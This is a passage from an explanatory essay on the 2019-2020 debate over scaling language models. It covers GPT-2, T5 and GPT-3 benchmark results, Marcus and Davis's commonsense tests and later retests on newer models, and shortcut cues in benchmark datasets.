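# The case against scaling language models in 2019 and 2020, and how its objections fared

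## Language models and the case for scaling them in 2019 and 2020

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict the missing or next piece of a text. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers at Google and at OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, built a series of increasingly large models, and the larger ones did better on most of the tests they tried. Scaling means increasing the size of the model, the amount of training text and the amount of computation while keeping the same basic design. Some of these researchers thought scaling should continue for a long time. A number of linguists, psychologists and computer scientists disagreed, arguing that larger models would still understand nothing, that almost nobody could afford them, or that the gains would soon run out. Whether those objections were reasonable depends on what the models were and what their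 builders had already measured when the critics wrote.

### How a language model learns

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. When the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, writing in The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (January 2020), gave OpenAI's model GPT-2 a sentence about growing up in Athens, followed by "I speak fluent", the model supplied "Greek". Multiplying such predictions together gives the probability of a whole text, a standard formula that Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, took as their starting point in February 2019:

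p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Each s is a token, and the bar means "given". To write text, the program uses these probabilities to pick the next token, appends it and repeats.

The model calculates the probabilities using adjustable numbers called parameters. (In the formula for a straight line, y = ax + b, the parameters are a and b; GPT-2 has 1.5 billion.) To set them, the training program takes a stretch of real text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Training reduces the loss, which is the average of −log p over all the tokens predicted, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. A model that gave the correct token a probability of one quarter every time would have a loss of log 4, about 1.39. Researchers often report perplexity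 instead, which is the exponential of the loss; lower is better for both. In this example the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing blindly among four equally likely tokens.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict general text. GPT-2, for example, learned to predict the text of millions of web pages. At the time, researchers usually then trained the model further on examples of a single task, which they called fine-tuning. One such example pairs "I hate pigeons" with a second sentence about animosity towards pigeons and gives the answer "entailment", since the first sentence implies the second. Fine-tuning gave high scores, but *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported that it typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for every new task.

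The alternative is to leave the parameters unchanged and put the task into the prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains no worked examples. Radford and colleagues, for instance, got GPT-2 to summarise news articles by adding "TL;DR:" to the end of each one. A few-shot prompt contains some examples, such as a dozen English sentences with their French translations, followed by a new English sentence to translate.

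### BERT, GPT-2, T5 and GPT-3

Four models carried most of the argument. The figures are for the largest version of each.

| Model | Published | Parameters | Pretraining text | Main way of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (Google) | October 2018 | about 0.3 billion | 3.3 billion words | fine-tuning |
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 40 GB from 8 million web pages | zero-shot |
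| T5 (Google) | October 2019 | 11 billion | 750 GB of web text | fine-tuning |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens | zero-, one- and few-shot |

BERT, GPT-2, T5 and GPT-3 are all Transformers, a kind of neural network introduced in 2017 in which each position in a text draws on a weighted average of other positions. Google's researchers trained BERT and T5 to fill in missing parts of a text using the words on both sides of the gap. GPT-2 and GPT-3 instead predict each word from the words before it. This suits them to generating text, though Brown and colleagues suspected it might make them weaker at comparing two passages.

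The training texts differ in quality as well as in size. For GPT-2, OpenAI wanted readable pages without paying people to read them, so it collected pages linked from the discussion site Reddit that had earned at least three points there. For T5, described in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) started with one month of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They discarded most of it using crude rules, such as removing any page with a curly bracket because it was probably computer code. GPT-3's mixture combined a filtered Common Crawl with books, Wikipedia and a larger version of the Reddit collection. OpenAI sampled the better sources more often, so training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the Common Crawl text.

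### What a sceptic could have known, and when

In February 2019 the evidence for scaling came from four sizes of GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained and run zero-shot on the same tests. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, which people can guess only if they have read the wider context. In the Children's Book Test, it chooses which of ten words fills a gap. The last two columns below give perplexity on two standard collections of text, where lower is better.

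| Parameters | LAMBADA (% right) | Children's Book Test, names (% right) | Penn Treebank (perplexity) | One Billion Word (perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier system | 59.2 | 82.3 | 46.5 | 21.8 |
| 117 million | 46.0 | 83.4 | 65.9 | 75.2 |
| 345 million | 55.5 | 87.1 | 47.3 | 55.7 |
| 762 million | 60.1 | 88.0 | 40.3 | 44.6 |
| 1,542 million | 63.2 | 89.1 | 35.8 | 42.2 |

Every column improves with each increase in model size. By the authors' count, the largest model beat the best earlier result on seven of eight datasets without training on any of them. The exception was One Billion Word, whose makers had shuffled its sentences, removing the long-range structure GPT-2 could use.

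Radford and colleagues also noted that all four models "still underfit WebText", the Reddit collection. This was more telling than any single score. A model that has learned all it can from its data begins to memorise, so its loss keeps falling on the training pages but stalls on pages held back from training. GPT-2's two losses were close together and fell together as the model grew, and longer training was still helping. A reader in early 2019 therefore had good grounds to expect that a bigger GPT-2 would predict text better.

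It was less clear how useful better prediction would be. On a set of factual questions, the smallest version of GPT-2 did no better than a trivial baseline of 1%, and the largest answered 4.1% correctly. GPT-2's summaries barely outscored three sentences picked at random from the article. It scored 55 points on a reading-comprehension test, compared with 89 for people. "Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-2, described its zero-shot performance as "still far from use-able" in practice.

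T5 supplied a different sort of evidence in October 2019. SuperGLUE is a set of eight language tasks whose designers meant them to be beyond the systems of the day yet solvable by most college-educated English speakers. T5 scored 88.9 on it. The previous best was 84.6, and people score 89.8. BERT's large version had scored 69.0 only months before. Raffel and colleagues also published the scores of five sizes of T5:

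- 60 million parameters: 63.3
- 220 million: 76.2
- 770 million: 82.3
- 3 billion: 86.4
- 11 billion: 88.9

This list supports two readings. Each step multiplies the parameters by roughly four and adds fewer points than the last, from 12.9 down to 2.5, which suggests that scaling is nearing its limit. But a score close to the human score has little room left to rise, and each of the first three steps closed about half of the remaining gap, while the last closed about three quarters. The scores alone are not enough to tell which reading is right.

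Much of the improvement from BERT to T5 came from more training text and a better recipe, not from model size. The linguist Tal Linzen, a critic of the trend, argued that the two models differed mainly in scale and that the jump between them reflected no significant innovation (Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*). The T5 team had already tested the effects of training and design at a fixed size of 220 million parameters. Raising the baseline design's training from 34 billion tokens to about a trillion lifted its SuperGLUE score on validation data from 71.4 to 73.9. The improved design scored 75.6 with the same trillion tokens, so the design changes added 1.7 points, compared with 2.5 from about thirty times more training. The 220-million-parameter T5 also beat BERT's large version, which had more parameters. T5 set no records on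 translation, where the team conceded that scale and English-only pretraining might not be enough.

By May 2020 the evidence was much stronger. OpenAI trained eight sizes of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens each. The loss followed a power law, in which multiplying the computation by a fixed factor multiplies the loss by a fixed factor below one. OpenAI researchers had described this pattern earlier in 2020, and GPT-3 extended it by another two orders of magnitude of computation with only a slight departure. Brown and colleagues raised the concern that a lower loss might only reflect better modelling of quirks in the training text. Their few-shot scores for each model size on two benchmarks, TriviaQA and ANLI, are relevant to this concern. TriviaQA consists of general-knowledge questions. ANLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence implies another. Its makers chose items that had fooled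 earlier models, and guessing gets about 33% right.

| Parameters | SuperGLUE | TriviaQA | LAMBADA | ANLI, round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 50.2 | 7.0 | 22.0 | 32.1 |
| 350 million | 56.2 | 16.3 | 40.4 | 32.5 |
| 760 million | 56.8 | 26.5 | 63.2 | 30.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 60.0 | 32.1 | 57.0 | 32.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 64.3 | 42.3 | 78.1 | 33.5 |
| 6.7 billion | 63.6 | 51.6 | 79.1 | 33.1 |
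| 13 billion | 66.9 | 57.5 | 81.3 | 33.3 |
| 175 billion | 73.2 | 71.2 | 86.4 | 36.8 |

Three of the columns rise, with a dip here and there. The ANLI column stays flat through seven sizes and moves a little at the eighth. (The last step is also much the largest, a factor of about 13 where the others are factors of two or three.)

Larger models also gained more from examples in the prompt, which was new. On LAMBADA, worked examples cut the smallest model's score from 42.7 to 22.0, because it could not make sense of the format, but raised the largest model's score from 76.2 to 86.4. The scaling camp's most striking result was in arithmetic. The 13-billion-parameter model got two-digit addition and subtraction right about half the time, while the 175-billion-parameter model got 100% of additions and 98.9% of subtractions right. Nobody looking only at the smaller models would have predicted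 that, so the result supports building larger models but is also a reason to doubt anyone who is confident about what they will do.

Sceptics still had plenty of reasons for doubt. On SuperGLUE's official test, GPT-3 scored 71.8, a little above fine-tuned BERT but 17 points below the best fine-tuned system, even though it had about sixteen times as many parameters as T5. The comparison is harsh, because GPT-3 had seen only 32 examples per task, but people who simply wanted high scores would make it. A model trained on the web may also have seen the test questions there. A bug had left some overlaps in GPT-3's training text, and retraining would have cost too much. OpenAI rescored the model on the questions it could show to be clean and found that most results barely changed, though it marked two benchmarks as doubtful.

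### The limitations GPT-3's authors listed

Critics of scaling could have taken much of their case from the GPT-3 paper itself. Brown and colleagues wrote that GPT-3 sometimes repeats itself, contradicts itself and loses coherence over long passages. It had trouble with everyday physics, such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. It did no better than chance at deciding whether a word has the same sense in two sentences.

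They then gave three causes. The training objective gives every token equal weight, whether or not it matters. Useful systems such as assistants might be better thought of as taking actions towards goals, whereas a language model only predicts. And a model trained on text alone has no connection to video or physical interaction, so it lacks "a large amount of context about the world". They concluded that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction", in which the training text provides its own right answers, "is likely to hit limits". As remedies, they suggested learning the objective from people, fine-tuning by reinforcement learning (training on rewards for good outputs) and adding images.

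"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also acknowledged that GPT-3 had poor sample efficiency (how much a model learns from a given amount of data), since it saw far more text in pretraining than a person does in a lifetime. The paper left open whether the model learned a new task from the examples in the prompt or only recognised one it had met in training, and suggested that the answer probably varied from task to task. It also acknowledged that a model of this size was expensive and inconvenient to run, that its decisions were hard to interpret, and that it kept the biases of its data.

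Despite these large concessions, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" cited its LAMBADA results to defend scaling as "still promising" against critics who had argued that it was not the way forward. Its view was that the gains from pure text prediction would end at some point but had not ended yet.

### Two claims that people ran together

Someone who argued for scaling in 2019 might have meant that larger models trained on more text would keep getting better at measurable tasks, which researchers can test by training more models. Or they might have meant that predicting text well enough would by itself amount to understanding it. Benchmark scores can't settle this second claim, because it also depends on what counts as understanding.

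Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made both claims within a few months. In the summer of 2019 he made the improvement claim, telling the journalist John Seabrook that GPT-2, with enough computation and data, would "do amazing things". In a lecture that March he had said that if such a machine could predict the next word perfectly, "that would be the equivalent of understanding". When Seabrook pressed him on this in *The Next Word* (2019), Sutskever said that he had used the word informally, and that a system that predicts well enough ought to understand, while one that predicts less well will understand incompletely. This qualification makes the claim more modest but also harder to test, since he did not say how good "well enough" is, and a defender can attribute any failure to prediction that is not yet good enough.

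Critics also mixed the two. Marcus opened his essay in The Gradient with the "amazing things" remark, spent most of it arguing that "prediction does not equal understanding", and ended with advice about where to invest. The advice does not follow from that argument alone, because a model could understand nothing, in Marcus's sense, and still keep improving at translation and question answering for years. Linzen separated the two more carefully. He granted that there had been real progress in applications but argued that it was "at best orthogonal" to the goal of machines that learn and generalise language as people do.

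### The main critiques and the parts of an objection

The critiques came from several directions:

- February 2019: Tom McCoy and colleagues found that BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another, paid little attention to word order.
- April 2019: Ari Holtzman and colleagues described how generated text falls into repetition.
- June 2019: Emma Strubell and colleagues estimated the carbon emissions of training large models.
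- October 2019: the psycholinguist Steven Pinker, in Seabrook's article, dismissed GPT-2's output as "superficially plausible gobbledygook".
- January 2020: Marcus published his tests of GPT-2, and in August he and Ernest Davis did the same for GPT-3.
- April 2020: Yonatan Bisk and colleagues argued that language needs experience of the world, and that expanding data and hardware was not the way forward.
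- May 2020: Linzen objected to benchmarks that ignore how much text a model has consumed.
- July 2020: Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning.

Most of these objections combine an observation of what a model got wrong, a diagnosis of why, and a forecast about whether scaling would fix it. Each part can be wrong independently of the others, so it helps to assess them separately.

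Marcus gave GPT-2 a sentence in which someone puts two trophies on a table and adds another, and the model put the total at five. Anyone with access to the model could try the same test. Marcus's diagnosis was that GPT-2 predicts words without keeping track of objects and events. Facebook's chief AI scientist responded that the model simply hadn't been trained specifically on numbers, and Marcus replied with similar errors about animals, objects and places. Marcus left his forecast mostly implicit in the essay. He wrote that massive data and computation had been tried, that the knowledge they yielded was still superficial, and that it was therefore time for "different approaches". Four months later, GPT-3 was adding two-digit numbers without error and without any special training in arithmetic. That result counts against the idea that scale could do nothing for numbers, but it doesn't show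 whether GPT-3 could keep track of objects and events as the trophy test required.

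## Failures of reasoning and common sense in GPT-2 and GPT-3

The trophy sentence was one of the short prompts that Marcus typed into public web versions of GPT-2 in the months before his January 2020 essay, to test whether the model could follow what was happening in the text it was continuing. In August 2020, he and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, tried more difficult prompts on GPT-3. Over the next three years, people on both sides of the argument ran many of the same prompts through newer models. The evidence is messy because the original tests were informal and the retests had most of the same faults.

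### What GPT-2 got wrong

In The Gradient, Marcus began by granting that GPT-2's sentences were nearly always grammatical, and that in small samples readers often could not tell them from a native speaker's. GPT-2 stayed on topic, kept track of the characters in the prompt, and handled typos and missing words. It could sometimes answer plain factual questions, such as what to call the moon blocking the sun. Marcus was also impressed that nobody had written rules about boats or eclipses into the program.

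He then gave it openings that a reader can finish sensibly only by following what has happened so far:

- Counting: Marcus put one cookie on each of four plates. GPT-2 gave the total as 24.
- Places: someone leaves their keys in a pub at an army base and goes home. GPT-2 put the keys in "a little tower in England somewhere".
- Deduction: everyone in Springfield loves Susan, and Peter lives in Springfield. GPT-2 concluded that Peter had not known until that night that Susan was a ghost.

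The tests of which language a person speaks were more revealing. GPT-2 had correctly matched Athens, Rome, Rio de Janeiro and Shanghai to their languages, so Marcus tried five smaller places that appear less often in text. GPT-2 got only Figueres, in Spain, right. Its output had the speaker from Mykonos fluent in Creole, the one from Hamburg in English, and the ones from Cleveland and Trenton in Spanish. When Marcus asked which language a man from Delphi most likely speaks, GPT-2's output over repeated tries included Greek, Latin and "Coptic Arabic".

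Marcus also reported that GPT-2 was right about 20.6% of the time on a pilot benchmark he had presented at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in December 2019. He did not report the number of questions or how people did on them, so readers can conclude little from the figure except that GPT-2 got most of them wrong.

### From the errors to the recommendation

Marcus argued from these errors to a recommendation about where to invest, and the steps in between are of very uneven quality.

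Marcus first argued that the errors were pervasive, not confined to numbers. His tests support this, since the model also made mistakes about objects, places, causes, medical advice and simple logic. He cited two systematic studies that also found its kind of reasoning unreliable. One can object that he tried few prompts, chose them himself, and mostly printed only one continuation of each, although the program picks its tokens partly at random. If the model gave the right answer, "three", a probability of 40% and spread the rest over dozens of other words, it would print a wrong answer more often than not, even though "three" was by far the most probable word. Marcus partly addressed this problem by trying a second web version that shows three continuations at a time, and he got the same sorts of results. A better test would have recorded the probability of each possible answer.

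Marcus's tests support his description of GPT-2's knowledge as "superficial and unreliable", but not his conclusion in the same essay that it "has no idea what it is talking about". A model with no connection between places and languages would not have got four famous cities right. Marcus suggested that the model failed on smaller places because the training text contained less about them. If so, a bigger model trained on more text should get more of them right, which is a prediction in favour of scaling.

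Marcus's third argument was that prediction is not understanding. He wrote that people predict words too, and read "blue" faster after "the sky is". But Shakespeare's audience understood him when he compared someone to a summer's day, even though they could not have predicted the comparison. For Marcus, comprehension means working out what has happened, such as that there are now three trophies on the table, and this was outside GPT-2's scope.

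The Shakespeare example shows that a person can understand a sentence without having predicted it, but not that a program trained to predict can never learn to work out what has happened. The right number in the trophy sentence depends on how many trophies are on the table. A model that kept count would therefore have a lower loss on such sentences than one that guessed a typical number, and training favours whatever lowers the loss. A model might still learn a simpler pattern, as GPT-2 mostly had, but this reflects how far one model had got rather than a limit of prediction itself.

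Marcus also advised investing in other approaches. He presented GPT-2 as a test of empiricism, the view associated with John Locke that a mind needs little built-in structure and learns nearly everything from experience. Marcus is a nativist, who thinks that people are born with mechanisms for representing objects, space and time. He wrote that empiricism had received "every advantage in the world" and had so far failed. But the evidence available in January 2020 didn't settle the question. GPT-2's scores were still rising with its size, and within months OpenAI had a model with more than a hundred times as many parameters. Still, Marcus only advised people to "consider" other approaches, and a sensible funder might do that without believing that scaling had failed.

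Another weakness of all the tests is that OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to continue web pages, and nothing in the prompts indicated that they were test questions. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022) made this point about the Trenton, New Jersey, prompt in *My Bet*. Native English speakers don't tell each other in English that they are fluent in English, so someone from Trenton who mentions being fluent in a language probably means another one, and Spanish is a good guess. A newer model that had also answered "Spanish" gave English when Alexander asked for the person's most likely first language. This defence works for Trenton and Cleveland but not for Mykonos, since no ordinary web page would describe a Greek islander who grew up speaking Creole.

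### The tests of GPT-3

OpenAI let journalists and some outside researchers use GPT-3 in the summer of 2020, but not Marcus and Davis. Marcus writes in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022) that Greg Brockman, the company's chief technology officer, promised them an invitation and "special priority" but never followed up. Douglas Summers-Stay, a colleague who did have access, ran the prompts for them. OpenAI opened the model to the public in November 2021.

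*Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) reports all 157 runs, covering about 80 different prompts. Summers-Stay ran most of the prompts twice. In one run he set the temperature, which controls the randomness of each token choice, to zero, so the program always took the most probable token. In the other he used his preferred settings, a temperature of 0.7 and a penalty on words the model had already used. Marcus and Davis judged 71 continuations successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed, meaning nearly right or barely possible.

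GPT-3's score of 71 out of 157 does not measure its success rate at common sense, because Marcus and Davis wrote the prompts to be hard. They also screened them on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and discarded every prompt that the game answered sensibly, without recording how many there were. They themselves called the totals "essentially meaningless". The writer Gwern (2020), who had spent weeks experimenting with GPT-3, pointed out that the game's makers had fine-tuned its model on adventure stories, and that the first reply to a custom prompt came from GPT-2. GPT-3 itself then answered about half of the prompts that the game had failed.

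The two settings gave very different results. In the first 44 runs on the list, which are mostly about drinks, soup, flour and furniture, GPT-3 succeeded in 14 of 23 runs at temperature zero and two of 21 at Summers-Stay's settings. Readers of the accompanying MIT Technology Review article, *GPT-3, Bloviator*, could learn this only by opening the full list. The article printed six failures. In one, someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette, and the story then moves to the founding of the Cremation Association of North America. At temperature zero, GPT-3 had continued the same prompt with the cigarette butt getting stuck in the glass, which Marcus and Davis had counted as a success. In another, a host saws a door in half to get a dining table through it. That continuation came from the temperature-zero run, and at the other settings GPT-3 had sensibly suggested taking the table apart.

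Marcus and Davis argued that GPT-3 was following the familiar shape of a story in which someone who can't smell a drink comes to harm. The best evidence for this is a group of runs that they scored mostly as successes. In each prompt, you pour a glass of cranberry juice, absent-mindedly add a teaspoon of something else, can't smell it because of a cold, and drink it. At temperature zero, you end up in hospital if you added bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant, and you die if you added grape juice. Marcus and Davis counted the first three as successes and the grape juice as a failure, but all four endings look much the same and seem to depend very little on what went into the glass. The three successes fit their explanation at least as well as the failure does.

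Their general conclusions went much further. They wrote in MIT Technology Review that GPT-3 learns correlations between words "and nothing more", and that a hundred times more input data had helped "only a bit". But the hundredfold increase was in the number of parameters. The text had grown about elevenfold, from 40 gigabytes for GPT-2 to the article's own figure of 450 for GPT-3. They also published no GPT-2 results on the same set, so they had nothing to measure the improvement against.

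### Whether a failed prompt shows missing knowledge

Marcus and Davis expected defenders of GPT-3 to reword the prompts until the model answered correctly, and they tried this themselves. They told the model that some mixtures are dangerous and others are fine, described the cranberry and grape juice again, and offered "dangerous" and "safe" as answers. GPT-3 picked "safe", but Marcus and Davis were not impressed, because nobody can know in advance which wording will give the right answer.

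Gwern took the opposite view, arguing that a prompt can prove that a model knows something but not that it doesn't. A failure may come from a badly written prompt, too few examples or the wrong temperature, so he thought testers should check whether any prompt works. A good example is the task of deciding whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Brown and colleagues had found GPT-3 no better than chance at this, but according to Gwern, better prompts later raised its score above 70%, so the earlier failure was due to the prompt.

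Under Gwern's rule, however, only successes count as evidence, so no number of failures can show that a model lacks an ability. A sufficiently helpful prompt can also supply the reasoning being tested. The reworded juice question had two possible answers and a strong hint about what to consider, so one correct reply is weak evidence of reasoning.

I think they were mostly talking about different things, since Gwern asked what the model contained and Marcus and Davis asked whether anybody could rely on it. Some later tests by Davis (2022), in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, show how both could be right. Sally's cow died yesterday, and when will it be alive again? GPT-3 worked out that someone must bury the cow and that a new one takes nine months to be born, and so answered nine months. But when Davis asked whether a dead cow called Bess would *ever* be alive again, GPT-3 said never. The word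 "when" takes for granted that the cow will come back, and the model went along with it. So it had the fact, in Gwern's sense, and a slightly crooked question was enough to lose it. (Davis said that he had picked these examples for failure to some extent.)

### The 2022 exchange and the rerun of the whole set

By 2022 OpenAI had a newer version of GPT-3, and Alexander used it to retry the prompts Marcus had made famous. He thought he saw a cycle in which a new model appears, Marcus finds simple things it can't do and blames its lack of real intelligence, a bigger model does those things, and Marcus finds others.

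The new GPT-3 got between five and seven of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed right, depending on how strictly the answers are marked. It gave the correct totals of three trophies and four cookies, and named Greek as the language of the speaker from Mykonos. It still wrote, wrongly, that a water bottle that had broken and lost all its water would be a third full. Alexander also tried a similar prompt alongside each one, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's own examples to the training text. He then tested the model on the six failures from the magazine article and gave it four and a half out of six. It got the half mark for a prompt about a lawyer whose suit is stained and who decides to go to court in a bathing suit. It wrote that this would not normally be appropriate, but then suggested how the lawyer might argue for it.

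Marcus listed the same bathing-suit answer among the examples that had "stood the test of time". He accepted that newer models were more likely to get any given example right, but he saw no reason to think that the underlying problem, "a lack of cognitive models of the world", had gone away. The newer models had more text to match against, and no one outside OpenAI could rule out that they had also trained on his examples.

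In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) also made a sharper complaint, that Alexander's method could find improvement but not deterioration because he had retried only prompts that the old model failed. If GPT-3 had not improved at all and every prompt were a coin toss, rerunning six old failures would produce three right answers on average, and four or more about a third of the time. Alexander's score on those six is therefore weak evidence of improvement. His score on the nine GPT-2 prompts is much better evidence. If GPT-3 had been no better than GPT-2 was on Marcus's pilot benchmark, where GPT-2 got about one answer in five right, it would have got five or more of the nine right only about 2% of the time.

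Davis and Marcus reran the whole set, 80 prompts at a single setting, and got 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers, so 50% were right, up from 45%. Some answers had got worse. Given a prompt in which six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join, GPT-3 had correctly answered seven in 2020 but now answered five. In another answer, a meeting that starts at 3:30 runs for over an hour, and the narrator still catches the 4:30 train. Asked to date a photograph that shows both Gustav Klimt, who died in 1918, and Andy Warhol, who was born in 1928, GPT-3 put it no earlier than 1928, although no such photograph could exist.

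These are real errors of reasoning, and they are hard to blame on the wording. But I doubt that the five-point rise fairly measures two years' progress. Davis and Marcus reported that the new model was much less likely to give bizarre answers or wander off the subject, but their strict marking hides this. For example, they failed an otherwise good answer about soup because it suggested asking the waiter for a fork if there were no spoons. In the juice prompts, the drinker now tastes the bleach and spits it out, while the grape juice will "probably be fine". The ending now depends on what is in the glass, which it did not in 2020. This hardly changes the tally, since bleach had already counted as a success at temperature zero and grape juice only moved up from failure to flawed.

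Neither retest shows much about the effect of size alone. Alexander called the new model bigger, and his title credits size with the fixes. But Marcus identified it as InstructGPT, a version with some additional training by reinforcement learning, so that training may account for some or all of the fixes.

### Does fixing the examples fix the fault?

Alexander did not claim to have refuted Marcus. He compared GPT-3 with ELIZA, a 1966 keyword-matching chatbot whose makers could fix any single embarrassing reply without giving it anything like human intelligence. But he objected that none of Marcus's examples identified the missing quality, because the next model or the one after handled each of them correctly. Marcus answered that his argument had never depended on the exact examples, but on whether he and Davis could still easily find failures of the same kinds. He offered to bet that they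 could do so within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4.

Both have a point, but if getting an old example right only shows that a model had more text to match against, and every new failure confirms the fault, then no result from this sort of testing could count against Marcus. Alexander rightly turned down the bet, since a model could get far better at reasoning and still fail *some* prompt that two experts had spent a day on. The rate of failure on new prompts, written to a fixed recipe before anyone has seen the model, would bear on the dispute. Marcus and Davis never set up such a series. They were honest in warning people not to use their collection as a benchmark, but that left both sides arguing from anecdotes.

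Marcus did commit himself to forecasts in his next reply, *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022). He objected that he had never claimed to prove anything, and that the failures were evidence for a scientist to weigh. He put the chance that AI would need a change of basic approach at 90%, and the chance that it would need to include explicit handling of symbols at 80%. He accepted two of Alexander's bets on these questions. He also said he would post a video admitting he was wrong if a future "GPT-10", built just like GPT-3 only bigger, could watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters' motives. This is a proper forecast, but any extra ingredient in the later model would mean that the test had not taken place.

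GPT-4 arrived in March 2023. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023) reported that it answered all fifteen of the prompts that Alexander had quoted. One of these was a story about buying a toy top that Davis and Marcus had taken from a 1972 doctoral thesis, and which they had described in 2020 as still out of reach. The tallies so far look like this:

| Prompts | Model | Right |
|---|---|---|
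| Nine that GPT-2 had failed | GPT-3, 2022 version | 5 to 7 of 9 |
| Six that GPT-3 had failed in 2020 | GPT-3, 2022 version | 4.5 of 6 |
| The full set, mostly at two settings | GPT-3, 2020 version | 71 of 157 |
| The full set, at one setting | GPT-3, 2022 version | 40 of 80 |
| The nine and the six together | GPT-4 | 15 of 15 |

By then the prompts had been on the web for years, and readers of the post argued about how that affected the result. One strongly suspected that OpenAI had deliberately added Marcus's questions to the training text. Another replied that pages discussing the prompts mostly print the wrong answers, so training on them shouldn't help much. A third had reworded a couple of the examples and found that GPT-4 did just as well. None of this is conclusive, but a model that had only memorised the answers should have done worse on the reworded examples.

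GPT-4 still made reasoning errors. Arkoudas (2023), in *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, called its improvement over earlier models impressive, but after analysing its answers to 21 varied reasoning problems in detail, he concluded that it could not reason. Marcus would therefore probably have won his bet.

### Model reasoning since GPT-4

"GPT-4 can't reason" has held up poorly as a claim about language models in general. Large AI systems have since won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped people solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology, according to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*.

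These results are hard to reconcile with what Marcus and Davis wrote about "cutting and pasting" variations on familiar text. The Olympiad sets new problems each year, and contestants have to prove their answers. Anyone writing a long proof also has to keep track of many objects and what has already been established about them, which is far harder than keeping track of three trophies, as GPT-2 failed to do. A single mistake can invalidate the proof.

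The medals do not show whether scaling alone would have been enough. Benjamin Todd's *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* (2025) attributes the better performance of newer "reasoning" models to their ability to double-check their work, and describes them as language models with a lot of extra reinforcement learning. The extra training could count as an addition to scaling or as the change of approach Marcus asked for.

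The argument over whether language models understand language continues much as before. The Yale Review grants these achievements but still denies that appearing to understand language is the same as understanding it the way people do. An Olympiad medal can't settle that dispute, and it isn't a good guide to how often the same system gets ordinary questions wrong. Olympiad problems are carefully worded, and judges mark the answers. Someone who asks whether it's safe to drink what is in the glass may word the question badly and has no judge to catch a wrong answer. The risk of such errors was the part of Marcus and Davis's complaint that had the most practical force in 2020.

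## High benchmark scores earned by shortcuts

Marcus and Davis chose their prompts by hand to find failures. Other critics examined high benchmark scores, using controlled experiments and, in most cases, far larger test sets. They argued that a model could do well on a benchmark without having the skill the benchmark was meant to measure. It could instead use a shortcut, a surface pattern in the test's data that happens to go with the right answer. If shortcuts explained the rise in scores from BERT to T5, the rise would be poor evidence that the larger model had more ability.

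### Why "not" gives away the answer

The clearest case comes from natural language inference, the task used in the pigeon example and in ANLI. The model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It labels the hypothesis an entailment if the premise implies it, a contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral if the premise leaves it open. To get enough items for two widely used collections, SNLI and MultiNLI, researchers paid online crowdworkers to write one hypothesis of each kind for each premise. MultiNLI has 393,000 training items.

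A worker asked to contradict "a man is sleeping" can do it most quickly by writing "the man is not sleeping", while a worker who needs an entailed sentence has little reason to use "not". Over thousands of items, "not" comes to predict contradiction. Linzen pointed out that this rule is not valid in general, because "the man is awake" entails "the man is not sleeping".

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) measured how well such habits predict the labels. A simple word-counting classifier, trained on the hypotheses without the premises, correctly labelled 67% of SNLI's test items and about 53% of MultiNLI's. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%. Negation was only one of the cues. Workers often made neutral sentences by adding a reason or purpose, which made them longer, and entailed ones by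 replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". The SNLI instructions may have encouraged this, since their example turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors".

They then divided the test items into those the word-counter got right and those it got wrong. The best of three leading models scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The cues had clearly raised the models' scores. But a model using only those cues would have got almost none of the hard items right, so the best model must usually have made some use of the premise.

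### BERT on arguments and on word order

In the next two experiments, the shortcuts explained far more of the score. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, studied a test in which each item gives a claim, a reason and two possible assumptions linking them. The model has to pick the assumption that makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The two assumptions are that other search engines don't redirect to Google and that they all do.

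Fine-tuned BERT reached 77% in the best of 20 runs, three points below people with no training in the task. Niven and Kao doubted that it had learned enough about search engines and monopolies to do this, so they fine-tuned it again on the two assumptions alone, without the claim or reason. That should have made the task impossible, but the best run still scored 71%. The strongest single cue was the word "not", which appeared in only one of the two assumptions in 64% of items. In those items, choosing the assumption with "not" was right 61% of the time, but this fell to 52% in the test portion, so BERT must have been combining many weaker cues.

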